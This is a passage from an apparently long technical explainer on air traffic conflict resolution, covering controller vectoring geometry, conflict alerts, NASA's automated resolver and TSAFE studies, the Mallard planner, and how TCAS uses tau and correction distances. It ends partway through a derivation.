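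Changing speed disturbs the flight plan least, since the route and level stay the same, but it works slowly. The speed-control article in SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* gives the rule that a speed difference of 6 knots, or about Mach 0.01, produces one mile in ten minutes. When flight A reaches the crossing in ten minutes, flight B will be 4 miles short of it but needs to be 7.1 miles short. To add the other 3.1 miles, flight B would have to slow down by about 18 knots immediately. If the two aircraft were due at the crossing at the same moment, it would have to slow down by about 42 knots, which is a large reduction for a jet at cruising height. The controller also has to keep checking that the crew are holding the speed and that the wind has not changed.

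A direct route lets an aircraft skip part of its planned route and go straight to a later point. It usually shortens the flight, and the controller needs only one message to resolve the conflict and return the aircraft to its route. But it works only if the planned route bends in a useful direction, and the later point is often in another sector, whose controller may refuse. The flight may also run into a headwind that the dispatcher had planned to avoid, reach a busy airport too early, or meet a new conflict on the way.

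When one aircraft is climbing or descending, the controller can instead assign it a vertical rate that takes it through the other's level in time. The controller needs to allow a margin, because a crew told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute may manage only 1,300.

A vector will solve almost any conflict unless weather or closed airspace blocks the necessary headings. It usually makes the flight longer, and the controller must remember to return the flight to its route. For flights A and B, a level change is better if level 340 or 360 is free. If neither is, an early vector of a few degrees adds very little distance.

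### Which way to turn

Controllers can usually resolve a conflict most efficiently by taking the aircraft that will reach the crossing point second and turning it towards the other one, according to the vectoring article in SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*. This puts the second aircraft behind the first, although the manoeuvre looks dangerous on a map.

Suppose the controller acts when flight A is 40 miles from the crossing and flight B is 44. Flight B is heading 135 degrees, and flight A is ahead of it to the right. Turning flight B 5 degrees to the right, to heading 140, increases the miss distance from 2.8 miles to 5.4. Turning it 5 degrees to the left reduces the miss distance to about a quarter of a mile. The left turn lengthens flight B's path to flight A's track, but it also moves the crossing point farther along that track, so the two aircraft arrive there almost together.

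Flight B has a head start in this manoeuvre because it was already going to pass behind. In the worst case both aircraft would reach the crossing point at the same moment. If each is *D* miles away when flight B turns towards flight A by an angle θ, the formula for the closest point of approach simplifies to

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,D\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

| Time before the crossing | Turn needed for 5 miles | Rounded up to a multiple of 5 degrees |
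|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 5.1° | 10° |
| 5 min | 10.1° | 15° |
| 3 min | 16.9° | 20° |
| 2 min | 25.5° | 30° |

The last column matters because controllers usually give headings in multiples of five. The formula ignores wind and the time an aircraft takes to turn, so late turns have to be larger than the table suggests. SKYbrary's advice agrees well with the table. A conflict three or four minutes away may need a turn of 20 degrees or more, whereas resolving one early adds almost nothing to the length of the flight.

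### The cost of a dogleg

In the worst case, both aircraft are 40 miles from the crossing with five minutes to go. A 10-degree turn would keep them only 4.9 miles apart, just short of the minimum, so the controller turns flight B 15 degrees to the right, to heading 150. After 41.4 miles, flight B is level with the crossing point but 10.7 miles to the side. It then turns left to heading 120 and rejoins its route 40 miles beyond the crossing.

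The aircraft pass about 7.4 miles apart. (If flight B had made the same detour to the left, it would have passed in front of flight A, with a miss of about 5.7 miles.) The detour replaces 80 miles of planned route with two legs of 41.4 miles, and the delay is

$$\frac{80}{8}\left(\frac{1}{\cos 15^\circ}-1\right) = 0.35\ \text{minutes},$$

or about 21 seconds.

The dogleg's 21-second delay is three times the 7-second margin at a crossing where two flights are planned 60 seconds apart. If flight B is due at such a crossing later on, 60 seconds ahead of flight C, the delay reduces the gap to 39 seconds, and the two would pass 3.7 miles apart. The dogleg would then have created a conflict in a conflict-free plan, although the controller did nothing wrong. If flight B were due behind flight C instead, the delay would increase the gap.

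The controller can recover some of the lost time by sending flight B straight from the corner of the dogleg to a point on its route 160 miles past the original crossing. This reduces the total delay to about 13 seconds, which is still nearly twice the margin. Flying Mach 0.01 faster would recover all 21 seconds, but it would take about 28 minutes.

### From clearance to return

The executive gives flight B's crew the new heading and has to tell them why they are leaving their route and roughly for how long. The crew read the instruction back, and the executive checks the read-back, then watches for the turn on the radar. The executive has to word the instruction carefully because "turn left 10 degrees" sounds much like "turn left heading 010 degrees".

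Unless local arrangements differ, the controller must keep a vectored aircraft at least half the separation minimum, usually 2.5 miles, inside the edge of the controller's airspace. Flight B's dogleg takes it 10.7 miles to the side, so near a boundary it could require a call to the neighbouring sector or a different manoeuvre.

The executive has to wait until turning flight B back cannot bring the two aircraft into conflict again, and then tells the crew to resume their own navigation to a named point. If the executive forgets, flight B stays on heading 150. SKYbrary warns that this can surprise the next controller, especially where the planned route bends sharply at the boundary and the aircraft flies straight on. Before the handover, the planner therefore has to tell the next sector's controllers about any heading, unusual level or direct route they are not expecting.

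### Open and closed instructions

An open instruction, such as "turn right heading 150", tells the crew what to do now but leaves the rest of the flight undecided. The controller gives only an estimate of how long the instruction will apply.

A closed instruction specifies how the aircraft returns to its route. For flight B's dogleg, it would include a point 10.7 miles to the side of the crossing and another where the aircraft rejoins its route. Before flight B began to turn, the onboard flight management computer and the controller's system could both store that path and calculate the 21-second delay. A direct route to a named point is also closed, as is a temporary change of level if the clearance specifies where it ends.

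An open vector makes the stored plan wrong as soon as the aircraft turns. If nobody updates the plan, after five minutes the ground system's predicted position for flight B is the crossing point, although the aircraft is more than 10 miles away. The probe may keep reporting the conflict with flight A that the controller has already solved, and may miss a conflict with another aircraft near flight B's actual path.

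Radar shows the system where flight B is, but not when it will turn back to its route. If the software assumes that flight B will turn back at once, it predicts too short a flight. If it assumes that flight B will hold the heading, the predicted position moves another 21 miles from the route in ten more minutes. The controller can enter the heading into the system, which is better than leaving the old plan in place, but the system still has no return time because the controller has not decided on one.

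The times sent to later sectors and to the arrival airport are wrong for the same reason. If flight B returns at the same angle it left, every extra minute on the outbound heading delays it by about 4 seconds. If the controller is busy with another aircraft for two minutes, the added delay therefore uses up the whole 7-second margin.

Controllers still have good reasons to use open vectors. Giving one by radio takes a few seconds, and the controller can see how the encounter develops before choosing the way back. Reading out the coordinates of two new points would take longer, and the crew could easily mistype them.

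A data link removes much of that difficulty. The controller sends the new route as a digital message, and the crew check it, accept it and load it into the flight management computer. The ground system stores the same route, so both computers use the same plan. The exchange is too slow for a conflict two minutes away, for which the controller will use the radio, but it suits conflicts that the probe finds ten or twenty minutes ahead.

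Data sent down from the aircraft also improve the ground system's predictions. The eATM Portal, which presents Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management, lists several kinds. The altitude selected in the cockpit and the vertical rate help the software predict climbs and descents. Airspeed improves the estimated times, and roll angle helps predict turns. The aircraft's short-term intent gives the next part of its route. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.10-02a SPR-INTEROP/OSED* (2019) uses such improved predictions in the probe, the tactical tool and the software that checks whether flights follow their clearances.

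An aircraft can also send down the whole trajectory that its flight management computer has calculated. This corrects errors in the ground system's assumptions about weight, speed and wind. It doesn't resolve the uncertainty of an open vector, because the onboard computer has no data on where the vector will end either, so a downlinked trajectory is most useful when the controller has issued a closed clearance.

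### Short-term conflict alert

If the planner, the probe and the executive all miss a conflict, the control centre's short-term conflict alert system highlights the two aircraft on the controller's screen, sometimes with a sound. EUROCONTROL's guidelines for the system (2017) give a warning time of up to two minutes. The system works only for aircraft whose transponders report their altitude, and the controller has to decide how to resolve the conflict.

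The basic prediction is state-based, using each aircraft's position, speed and altitude from surveillance data. For flights A and B, a warning two minutes before their closest point would come when they were 23 miles apart. The controller must then understand the alert, choose a manoeuvre and transmit it, and the crew must read it back and carry it out. In the worst case, if these steps take half a minute, the necessary turn grows from 26 degrees to 34.

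The software can raise unnecessary alerts when a flight is climbing or descending. Suppose flight D is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute towards the path of flight B, which is at level 350. The controller has cleared flight D to stop at level 340. As flight D passes level 320, the software projects that it will climb through flight B's level in 90 seconds. It raises an alert, although the clearance is safe and the crew intend to follow it.

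Controllers often call an alert like flight D's a false alert. EUROCONTROL calls it a nuisance alert and reserves "false alert" for alerts with no real situation behind them, such as those caused by radar reflections. In a nuisance alert, the software has applied its rules correctly, but the controller doesn't need to act. Controllers would learn to disregard the system if it produced too many of these alerts.

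If the prediction includes the cleared level, the software predicts that flight D will stop at 340 and raises no alert. This shortens the warning if the crew climb past their cleared level. For example, if flight D's crew misheard the clearance and set 360, the software would alert the controller only when the flight climbed through 340. The controller would then have 30 seconds before flight D reached flight B's altitude, instead of the 90 seconds available when the prediction leaves out the cleared level.

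EUROCONTROL's guidance on running the system describes a trade-off in whether the software should use cleared levels. Software that ignores them gives advance warning of every missed level-off that would cause a conflict. If it uses them, it detects a missed level-off only once it has happened, and a wrong or missing entry by the controller can also affect the alert. However, using cleared levels allows the software to warn early when a controller mistakenly clears an aircraft to an occupied level. EUROCONTROL advises centres to use cleared levels only if controllers already have to enter them for other purposes.

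The level selected in the cockpit is a better input because it shows what the crew have told the autopilot to do. If flight D's crew set 360, the ground system can compare that with the clearance and show the difference before the aircraft passes 340. The SESAR Joint Undertaking tested alerts that used selected levels and found fewer nuisance alerts with no loss of relevant ones. The method can also detect when the wrong aircraft has accepted an instruction. It can't predict when a crew or autopilot will fail to level off at a correctly selected level, so the system still has to monitor the aircraft's actual altitude.

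A controller can miss the danger despite a warning. EUROCONTROL points out that people look for information that supports decisions they have already made, so a controller who has overlooked a conflict may also misread the alert. Its guidelines therefore exclude the alerting system from calculations of sector capacity, much as ICAO does not count collision avoidance systems towards separation. When an alert occurs, the controller must assess the situation without delay and act if necessary, but must not try to change an aircraft's flight path once its crew report a manoeuvre ordered by the on-board system.

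### Showing the safe routes

A probe lists conflicts, and a what-if function tests one solution at a time. Another type of tool shows all the safe options at once. The Maastricht control centre, which handles high-level traffic over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries, put such a display into service in 2024. The display marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the controller chooses from the rest.

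Displays of this kind usually deal with simple manoeuvres, such as a detour through one extra point. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, extended the idea to routes with several turns. Their software lays a grid over the sector, with cells 2.5 miles wide in the main tests, and works outwards from the aircraft:

1. Draw an ellipse around all the points through which the aircraft could fly and still reach its exit within the permitted delay, which was five minutes in the tests.
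2. Remove points less than 10 miles away and those that would need a turn of more than 60 degrees.
3. Remove points that the aircraft could not reach in a straight line without entering closed airspace or coming within 5 miles of other traffic. The fastest version treats each conflict as a solid object that casts a shadow, and removes the cells in the shadow.
4. Choose the remaining point that promises the shortest flight, and repeat the process from there until the aircraft reaches its exit.

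The controller can see the safe area, the routes the software checked and the conflicts that ruled some of them out. The resulting route is closed, meaning it includes the flight's return to its original route. In 2003, IFATCA asked for tools that account for closed airspace as well as pairs of aircraft, as this software does.

Zou and colleagues tested the route-planning software in a simulation of a sector above the Netherlands. Twenty aircraft entered at once, all at flight level 350, on randomly chosen routes that could cross about 100 times. The software planned them one after another, and each new route had to avoid those already fixed. The fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft on a laptop and found a safe route for 98.95 per cent of them, with a mean delay of 15 seconds. When it could add only one turning point, the success rate fell to 91.25 per cent. A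 version that calculated exact distances between aircraft found safe routes for 99.6 per cent but took 7.3 milliseconds.

These are good results for such crowded traffic, but a 98.95 per cent success rate still leaves about one aircraft in every five groups of twenty without a safe route. The controller would have to find another solution for that aircraft, such as a change of level. The software handles only one level and assumes constant speeds, instant turns and perfect knowledge of every aircraft's path. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the 5-mile minimum to allow for errors, as controllers do, although this would increase delay.

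The shortest safe route tends to pass close to the minimum distance, so the researchers tried a version that also rewarded extra space. With two aircraft, a strong preference for space increased the average closest distance from 36 to 43 miles and the mean delay from 5 to 23 seconds. With twenty aircraft, the same preference added only 2 miles to the average closest distance but raised the mean delay from 13 to 74 seconds, because the first aircraft took the space that later ones needed.

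A mean delay of 15 seconds is already twice the margin at flight B's later crossing, and the software plans only as far as the edge of the sector. A controller could see at once that a route was safe within that sector, but would need the next sector's trajectories to check whether it caused a conflict with flight C. Zou and colleagues have not yet tested the software with controllers, so they do not know whether controllers would understand its routes quickly enough to use them under pressure.

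## Software that resolves conflicts by changing the planned trajectory

In the early 2000s, NASA began to develop software that would resolve conflicts without a controller. Heinz Erzberger of NASA's Ames Research Center in California proposed the design, the Advanced Airspace Concept, because US planners expected traffic to triple by 2025 and controllers can separate only so many aircraft at once. His paper *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* describes a program on the ground that would calculate new trajectories and send them to aircraft by data link. Erzberger noted that controllers had used automatic conflict detection for more than 20 years, but no automatic resolver was ready for service. Traffic grew much more slowly than the planners expected, so the experiments at double and triple demand now mainly show how such software behaves under heavy load.

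The concept divides the work between two programs. The resolver handles conflicts about 2 to 20 minutes ahead. It calculates a complete trajectory that starts at the aircraft's present position, avoids the conflict and rejoins the original route, so its instructions are always closed. The Tactical Separation-Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE) acts when a loss of separation is less than about 2 minutes away. It issues a simple change of level, heading or speed and does not plan the return. TCAS stays on board in case both programs fail.

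### How the resolver chooses a trajectory

Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, and Kupfer, Farley and colleagues, in *Automated Conflict Resolution*, describe the resolver as a loop:

1. Predict the trajectories of all flights and find the pairs that will come too close.
2. Classify each conflict (two level aircraft, one climbing, two arrivals, and so on). Decide which aircraft would be better to move, and rank the possible manoeuvres.
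3. Sketch the first manoeuvre on the list, then calculate a full trajectory that accounts for the wind and the aircraft's performance. If the aircraft could not fly it, take the next manoeuvre.
4. Test the trajectory against all other traffic. It must clear the conflict, cause no new one and stay free of conflicts for a set time, typically 12 minutes. If it fails, go back to step 3.
5. Repeat until there is a level change, a turn and a speed change for each of the two aircraft, or as many of these six as the software can find. Choose the one with the least delay.

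The software handles urgent conflicts first. In the version that Refai and Windhorst tested in *Impact of Tactical and Strategic Weather Avoidance on Separation Assurance*, any conflict less than four minutes away took priority over other problems, such as storms. For less urgent conflicts, the software often waits. Kupfer and colleagues let it act on en route conflicts only in the last eight minutes before a loss of separation. According to Homola, Erzberger's reason for waiting was that many conflicts predicted earlier than that turn out to be false.

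Eight minutes before flights A and B would lose separation, flight A is 65 miles from the crossing and flight B is 69. Kupfer and colleagues made the resolver aim for 7 miles of separation instead of 5, to allow for errors. Turning flight B just over 5 degrees to the right would achieve this, and if it rejoined its route 69 miles beyond the crossing, it would lose about 4 seconds. Slowing flight B down would make it 44 seconds late at the crossing. The resolver would therefore choose the turn, unless a temporary change of level caused even less delay.

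A 4-second delay is within the 7-second margin at flight B's later crossing with flight C, but the resolver does not check this if that crossing is more than 12 minutes, or 96 miles, ahead.

### Nine simulations without errors

Kupfer and colleagues tested the resolver in 2008 on traffic recorded on 19 April 2007 in the airspace of three US control centres. They ran a full day at each centre with normal, double and triple demand, but limited the growth in arrivals at the main airports to 50 per cent.

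| Centre | Flights, normal and triple demand | Conflicts, normal and triple demand | Mean total delay of flights moved more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 7,888 and 20,130 | 1,028 and 3,886 | 1 min 19 s and 52 s |
| Fort Worth | 5,230 and 15,228 | 824 and 5,386 | 1 min 39 s and 3 min 9 s |
| New York | 8,258 and 20,643 | 1,326 and 4,531 | 1 min 23 s and 1 min 36 s |

The resolver found a solution for each of more than 27,000 conflicts, and each round of detection and resolution took less than a second. But in the simulation, every aircraft followed its trajectory perfectly, the wind forecast had no errors, and there was no delay while crews read messages. The experiment showed that the software could find safe trajectories even in very dense traffic, but not whether those trajectories would stay safe once real crews flew them.

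Resolving an en route conflict over Cleveland caused an average delay of 15.6 seconds at normal demand. Fort Worth was the hardest case. Almost all its arrivals passed over four points around Dallas/Fort Worth airport, so one aircraft was often in conflict with several others heading for the same point. Changing its trajectory could clear all those conflicts at once, and 47 per cent of arrival conflicts at triple demand disappeared this way. But arrivals had to cross the same point at the same level, which made safe trajectories harder to find and often slower. At higher demand, the average delay for an arrival conflict reached 74 seconds, and the software changed the trajectories of a few aircraft between 15 and 19 times each. Part of the problem came from the simulation, which placed the arrival points of neighbouring airports unrealistically close together. Even so, Kupfer and colleagues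 concluded that the resolver needed an arrival manager to sequence the aircraft and keep too many from reaching the same point at once. In *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM*, Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu later described a single method for handling conflicts, arrival sequences and storms.

### TSAFE and 100 real errors

The short-range program had a more realistic test. Paielli, in *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace*, ran TSAFE on recordings of 100 randomly chosen operational errors, which are losses of separation that the FAA attributes to a controller. When TSAFE detected a conflict, a simulator took control of both aircraft. It allowed ten seconds for the pilot to react and then flew the manoeuvre at a realistic rate of climb or descent. This version of TSAFE could change only levels. Paielli added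 its methods one at a time:

| Method added | Errors resolved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reject a new level that would cause a conflict | 18 |
| Stop a climb or descent at a temporary level | 53 |
| Move an aircraft to a different level for a while | 72 |
| Ask the crew to confirm a critical level-off | 84 |
| Correct missing or wrong cleared levels in the data | 94 |

In one of the recorded errors, an aircraft at level 360 was approaching another at 350 almost head-on when the controller cleared it down to 280. They passed 2 miles apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically. In the simulation, TSAFE rejected the new level as soon as it appeared in the system, and the aircraft stayed at 360. In the real event, the controller had given the crew the clearance a few seconds before typing the level. To get the full benefit, controllers would have to enter a clearance first and read it out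 only after the software had accepted it.

The level-off check covers cases like flight D, whose crew set level 360 after mishearing a clearance to 340. TSAFE would detect that a failure to stop at 340 would cause an immediate loss of separation, and would prompt the crew to confirm the level while they were still below it. Paielli's simulation assumed that the crew would then level off correctly.

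The last ten successes required better data. In those cases the controller had not entered the cleared level, had entered the wrong one, or had missed a crew's misunderstanding. No program can predict a climb from level flight if nothing in its data indicates that the crew intend to climb.

Most of the remaining failures were conflicts that TSAFE detected very late, between aircraft at or near the same level, where a turn might have helped. In *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, Erzberger and Heere (2008) proposed sending such short-range instructions to the aircraft automatically. They describe a method that turns one or both aircraft to a fixed heading, after which they fly straight. The instruction includes no return to the planned route, so the ground system has the same difficulty with it as with a controller's open vector.

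Operational errors are harder to resolve than routine conflicts, so a score of 84 does not mean that TSAFE would fail in 16 per cent of ordinary cases. Because every recording ended in a real loss of separation, the test could not measure how often TSAFE would move aircraft that were already safe.

### People against the resolver

Homola compared three ways of resolving conflicts. In the manual runs, participants drew new routes with a planning tool. In the interactive runs, they could also request a suggestion from the resolver software, and in the automatic runs the software worked alone. Four of the nine participants were retired controllers, four were pilots who had recently graduated in aviation, and one was a student about to apply for controller training. Each run lasted 30 minutes and had about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft in the airspace at a time.

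| Traffic | Losses of separation per run: manual | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

At triple traffic, people working without the resolver lost separation almost once a minute. The true rate might have been higher, because one retired controller gave up during both manual runs at this level and Homola excluded them from the averages. With the resolver's suggestions, the average workload rating at triple traffic fell from 5.1 to 2.9 on a scale of one to seven. The average delay per resolution fell from 81 seconds to 37, compared with 45 for the resolver alone. At normal traffic, manual resolutions added almost no delay on average, while automatic ones added 16 seconds, so the benefit appeared only when people had too much to do.

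The automatic resolver still performed poorly at triple traffic, with seven losses of separation in two runs, even though it received perfect warnings of every conflict. It had no TSAFE backup, could not use speed changes, and started at eight minutes, while the participants could start at twelve. Homola's results show that the resolver outperformed overloaded people, but not that it was safe enough to replace them.

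A larger study followed in 2012. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, analysed 1,076 conflicts from it. Five FAA front-line managers, one of them possibly retired, worked as controllers in five high-altitude sectors near Cleveland, under four arrangements:

- In the baseline, controllers gave all clearances by voice.
- In the next arrangement, a quarter of the aircraft had a data link, but only for handovers between sectors.
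- Then half the aircraft could receive new routes by data link, and controllers could ask the resolver and TSAFE for advice.
- Finally, every aircraft had a data link, and the software resolved most conflicts while controllers supervised.

The share of conflicts that controllers and software resolved by changing an aircraft's level fell from 83 per cent in the baseline to 19 per cent in the most automated arrangement, while the share resolved by changing its route or heading rose from 10 to 75 per cent. Mercer and colleagues attributed much of this to the data link, which spares controllers from reading out new routes by radio. The software also rarely chose level changes. Traffic increased with each arrangement, up to double the baseline, so the effect of the automation cannot be separated from that of the extra aircraft.

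A detour usually delays a flight more than a temporary level change does. By making detours easier, a data link may therefore cause more changes to the times that later sectors rely on.

Controllers also tended to act sooner than the software, which was designed to wait until eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation. A supervising controller could therefore see an unsolved conflict for several minutes before the software acted. In the most automated arrangement, after TSAFE turned an aircraft, the software sent it a new trajectory back to its original route.

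### Rerouting around storms

Storms require a longer look-ahead time because they are much larger than the space around an aircraft. Refai and Windhorst combined the resolver with two methods of avoiding storms. The short-term method changed routes when a storm was 20 minutes ahead or less. The long-term method looked 20 minutes to two hours ahead and reviewed routes every 15 minutes.

In a simulation of 4,800 US flights during the storms of 27 July 2006, adding the long-term method to the short-term one cut total airborne delay by 18 per cent and the number of storm entries by 13 per cent. Of the 135 entries that remained, 110 happened because storms appeared or moved in ways the forecast had not predicted.

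One flight shows why early planning helped. With only the short-term method, the software sent the flight towards a gap between storms and then had to change its route repeatedly. The flight needed eight changes and arrived 28 minutes late. With early rerouting, it needed three long-term and three short-term changes and arrived 5 minutes late.

Refai and Windhorst cut the delay from long-term rerouting by 35 per cent by starting detours 20 minutes before a storm instead of 10 and rejoining the route later. Allowing the software to shorten a detour after the forecast improved cut the delay by a further 15 per cent. The exact savings may not apply elsewhere, because the results come from a single day of weather and the software could not change aircraft's flight levels. The storm detours also increased the number of conflicts between aircraft.

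### Delay on the ground or in the air

The Fort Worth results had shown that a resolver performs poorly when too many flights arrive together. In *Strategic and Tactical Functions in an Autonomous Air Traffic Management System*, Windhorst, Lauderdale and colleagues addressed this by linking a later version of the resolver to a program that scheduled flights before take-off. In an earlier study they presented in August 2021, the resolver had left some conflicts unsolved when the schedule was missing or inaccurate. It could delay a flight by only about four minutes in the air, and the airspace near the airport filled up. For the new study, they let it put aircraft into holding patterns farther from the airport.

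The test used 54 flights to one runway at Newark. Windhorst and colleagues shifted the departure times to create a peak of 19 arrivals in 15 minutes, although the runway could take about 13. The flights entered the airport's airspace through three points. Without coordination, each point had a fixed third of the runway's capacity, or one flight every 210 seconds. Flights therefore waited at the busiest point even when the others were quiet.

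In the coordinated version, the scheduling program assigned each flight a time at its entry point that matched a landing time. It passed the entry times to the resolver, which used turns, speed changes and holding patterns to meet them. Average delay fell, although the number of manoeuvres rose from 86 to 94. Only five prevented a loss of separation. The rest kept flights on schedule, and the schedule had already removed most of the conflicts.

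Windhorst and colleagues then added errors to the predicted flight times, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes 41 seconds for the time from take-off to the entry point. The root-mean-square error in meeting entry times rose from 58 to 86 seconds, and average delay increased. The resolver still prevented every loss of separation.

The researchers also tested how much of the scheduled delay flights should take before departure. Let *G* be the average delay on the ground and *A* the average delay in the air. They assumed that a minute in the air costs twice as much as one on the ground, mainly because of fuel:

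$$\text{cost} = G + 2A = (G + A) + A .$$

Of the five splits tested, the cheapest took 75 per cent of the scheduled delay on the ground and 25 per cent in the air. Taking all of it on the ground would have been cheapest if the total delay, *G* + *A*, had stayed the same, but the total rose slightly. Some flights arrived later than predicted, and the runway had short gaps that no other aircraft was close enough to fill. When a few minutes of delay were planned in the air, the resolver could remove them if a landing slot opened early.

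The 75 per cent figure depends on the assumed cost ratio and on one artificial rush at one airport. The reason for keeping some delay in reserve should apply more widely, because departure times and winds are uncertain everywhere.

### Mallard and the repair of plans

NASA's resolver replaces the trajectory of one aircraft at a time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a program that keeps a plan for every flight in a sector and repairs only the parts that cause problems. The researchers work at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. They chose written rules over software that learns by trial and error so that controllers could see the reason for each instruction.

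Mallard works only in airspace with fixed routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft should stay within 1 mile of their lane's centre, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in opposite outer lanes.

Mallard starts with a nominal plan for each flight that is in the sector or due there within 15 minutes. In this plan, the flight climbs to its preferred level, follows its route, and descends as late as possible to its agreed exit level, as it would if there were no other traffic. Each action has a triggering condition, such as "when lateral separation exceeds 5 miles", rather than a clock time.

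Every few seconds, Mallard repeats this process:

1. Simulate all the plans for the next hour. Vary the wind and the pilots' response times, and check what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes.
2. Take the earliest conflict and classify it by the aircraft's vertical movement, headings and relative speed.
3. Trace the conflict back to the actions that caused it, and replace them with the first suitable manoeuvre from a ranked list. Leave the rest of the plan as it was.
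4. Simulate the whole sector again. If any conflict remains, return to step 2 with the repaired plans.
5. If three repairs in a row do not produce a safe plan for everyone, undo the latest one and try the next manoeuvre on the list.

Mallard accepts the first complete plan that is safe, even if a shorter route exists. It also avoids repeatedly making and undoing the same change. For example, once it has moved an aircraft to the right to avoid another, it cannot move that aircraft back to the left until the two have passed.

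The nominal plans keep flights A and B at level 350. Mallard might replace that part of flight B's plan with a descent to 340 and a climb back to 350 once flight A is more than 5 miles away. Flight B's later descent would stay in the plan. If the new simulation showed another aircraft in the way at 340, Mallard would undo the repair and try level 360.

Conditions partly solve the problem with open vectors. If the wind delays flight A, flight B stays at flight level 340 a little longer, and its plan still includes the climb. But the times of the climb and later crossings are still predictions.

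The limit of three repairs keeps the search small. With five possible manoeuvres for each conflict, Mallard would have to test at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sets of repaired plans. However, three repairs cannot remove four unrelated conflicts from the nominal plans. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and say that it could be higher, but each extra repair could multiply the worst-case number of simulations by five.

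If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure because it ignores fuel use and the agreed exit levels.

British controllers and instructors who went through example scenarios found that Mallard's reasoning broadly matched their own. In early tests on a few simple training scenarios, Mallard found conflicts and resolved them without causing new ones. Kent and colleagues gave no success rates, delays or computing times, and had not yet tested it on the full set of scenarios they use to assess such programs. Mallard handles conflicts in pairs, so it may fail to resolve those in a dense cluster of aircraft. It is also limited to the manoeuvres on its list, and its checks are only as accurate as the simulation they use. Controllers would have to take over when severe weather forces aircraft off the fixed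 routes.

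## How TCAS and ACAS X decide without knowing the route

TCAS works from radio replies, whereas the controllers and programs described so far all work from planned trajectories, some of them out of date. Airliners carry a version called TCAS II, which repeats its cycle of tracking and testing about once a second. The FAA booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) explains each stage.

### Interrogation and tracking

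A modern transponder broadcasts its aircraft's unique address once a second. TCAS picks up the address and interrogates that aircraft, and the transponder replies with its altitude. TCAS interrogates a distant aircraft once every five seconds and a closer one every second.

Older transponders have no individual address, so several may answer at once and garble each other's replies. TCAS therefore starts with a weak interrogation and follows it with stronger ones, using up to 24 steps in the forward direction. Before each new step, it sends a pulse that silences most transponders that have already answered.

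TCAS uses successive replies to calculate how quickly the range is changing and how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending. It must track aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles. Flights A and B come within that distance about 73 seconds before their closest approach, long after a medium-term conflict probe could have found the conflict.

Some TCAS units reduce radio traffic by tracking distant aircraft through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. These units go back to interrogating an aircraft when it is close in both range and altitude, so every advisory is still based on TCAS's own measurements.

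### Tau, a measure of time

TCAS measures danger mainly in time, because a fast aircraft ten miles away can be more urgent than a slow one at five. John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation, proposed this in 1956, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). The measure is called tau, and it equals the range *r* divided by the closing speed *c*:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{c} .$$

One minute before their closest approach, flights A and B are 11.7 miles apart and closing at 659 knots, which gives a tau of 64 seconds. Tau equals the true time to closest approach only if the aircraft are on a collision course. Otherwise, their closing speed falls as they approach, and tau overstates the time left.

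Simple tau fails when one aircraft catches up slowly with another. Suppose a flight is 10 knots faster than the one ahead at the same level, and TCAS orders a manoeuvre when tau reaches 35 seconds. The gap would by then be only 590 feet. TCAS therefore includes a correction distance, which engineers call DMOD. The FAA's booklet describes the effect in words, and the usual formula is

$$\tau_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r^2-D^2}{rc},$$

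where *D* is the correction distance. At long range, *D*² is too small to matter. As the range shrinks to *D*, the corrected tau falls to zero, however slowly the aircraft are closing. With *D* set to 1.1 miles, TCAS would alert the crew of the overtaking flight at a range of about 1.15 miles.

The thresholds depend on altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, they are:

| | Tau | Correction distance | Altitude difference |
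|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory | 48 seconds | 1.3 nautical miles | 850 feet |
| Resolution advisory | 35 seconds | 1.1 nautical miles | 700 feet |

The times are shorter at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, they are 25 and 15 seconds. Longer times would give crews more warning but also more unnecessary alerts.

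Another aircraft must meet both a range test and an altitude test before TCAS issues an advisory. It passes the altitude test if it is already within the altitude difference in the table, or if the two aircraft will soon be at the same altitude. Two aircraft in level flight 1,000 feet apart vertically therefore cause no alert, even if one passes directly over the other.

If a small delay put flights A and B on an exact collision course, TCAS would issue a traffic advisory 49 seconds before impact, when they were 9.2 miles apart, and a resolution advisory 13 seconds later, at 6.8 miles. The resolution advisory, which orders a manoeuvre, would come about 9 seconds before the aircraft lost separation.

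### Correct separation and the alarm

The corrected tau provides a way to check ICAO's requirement that correctly separated aircraft should not set off an alarm. Let *T* be the time left until the closest point, *d* the miss distance and *v* the relative speed. For two aircraft in steady flight, *r*² = *d*² + *v*²*T*² and *rc* = *v*²*T*, so

$$\tau_{\text{corrected}} = T+\frac{d^2-D^2}{v^2T} .$$

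As the aircraft approach, the first term shrinks and the second grows. If *d* is larger than *D*, their sum has a lowest value of

$$\tau_{\min} = \frac{2\sqrt{d^2-D^2}}{v} .$$

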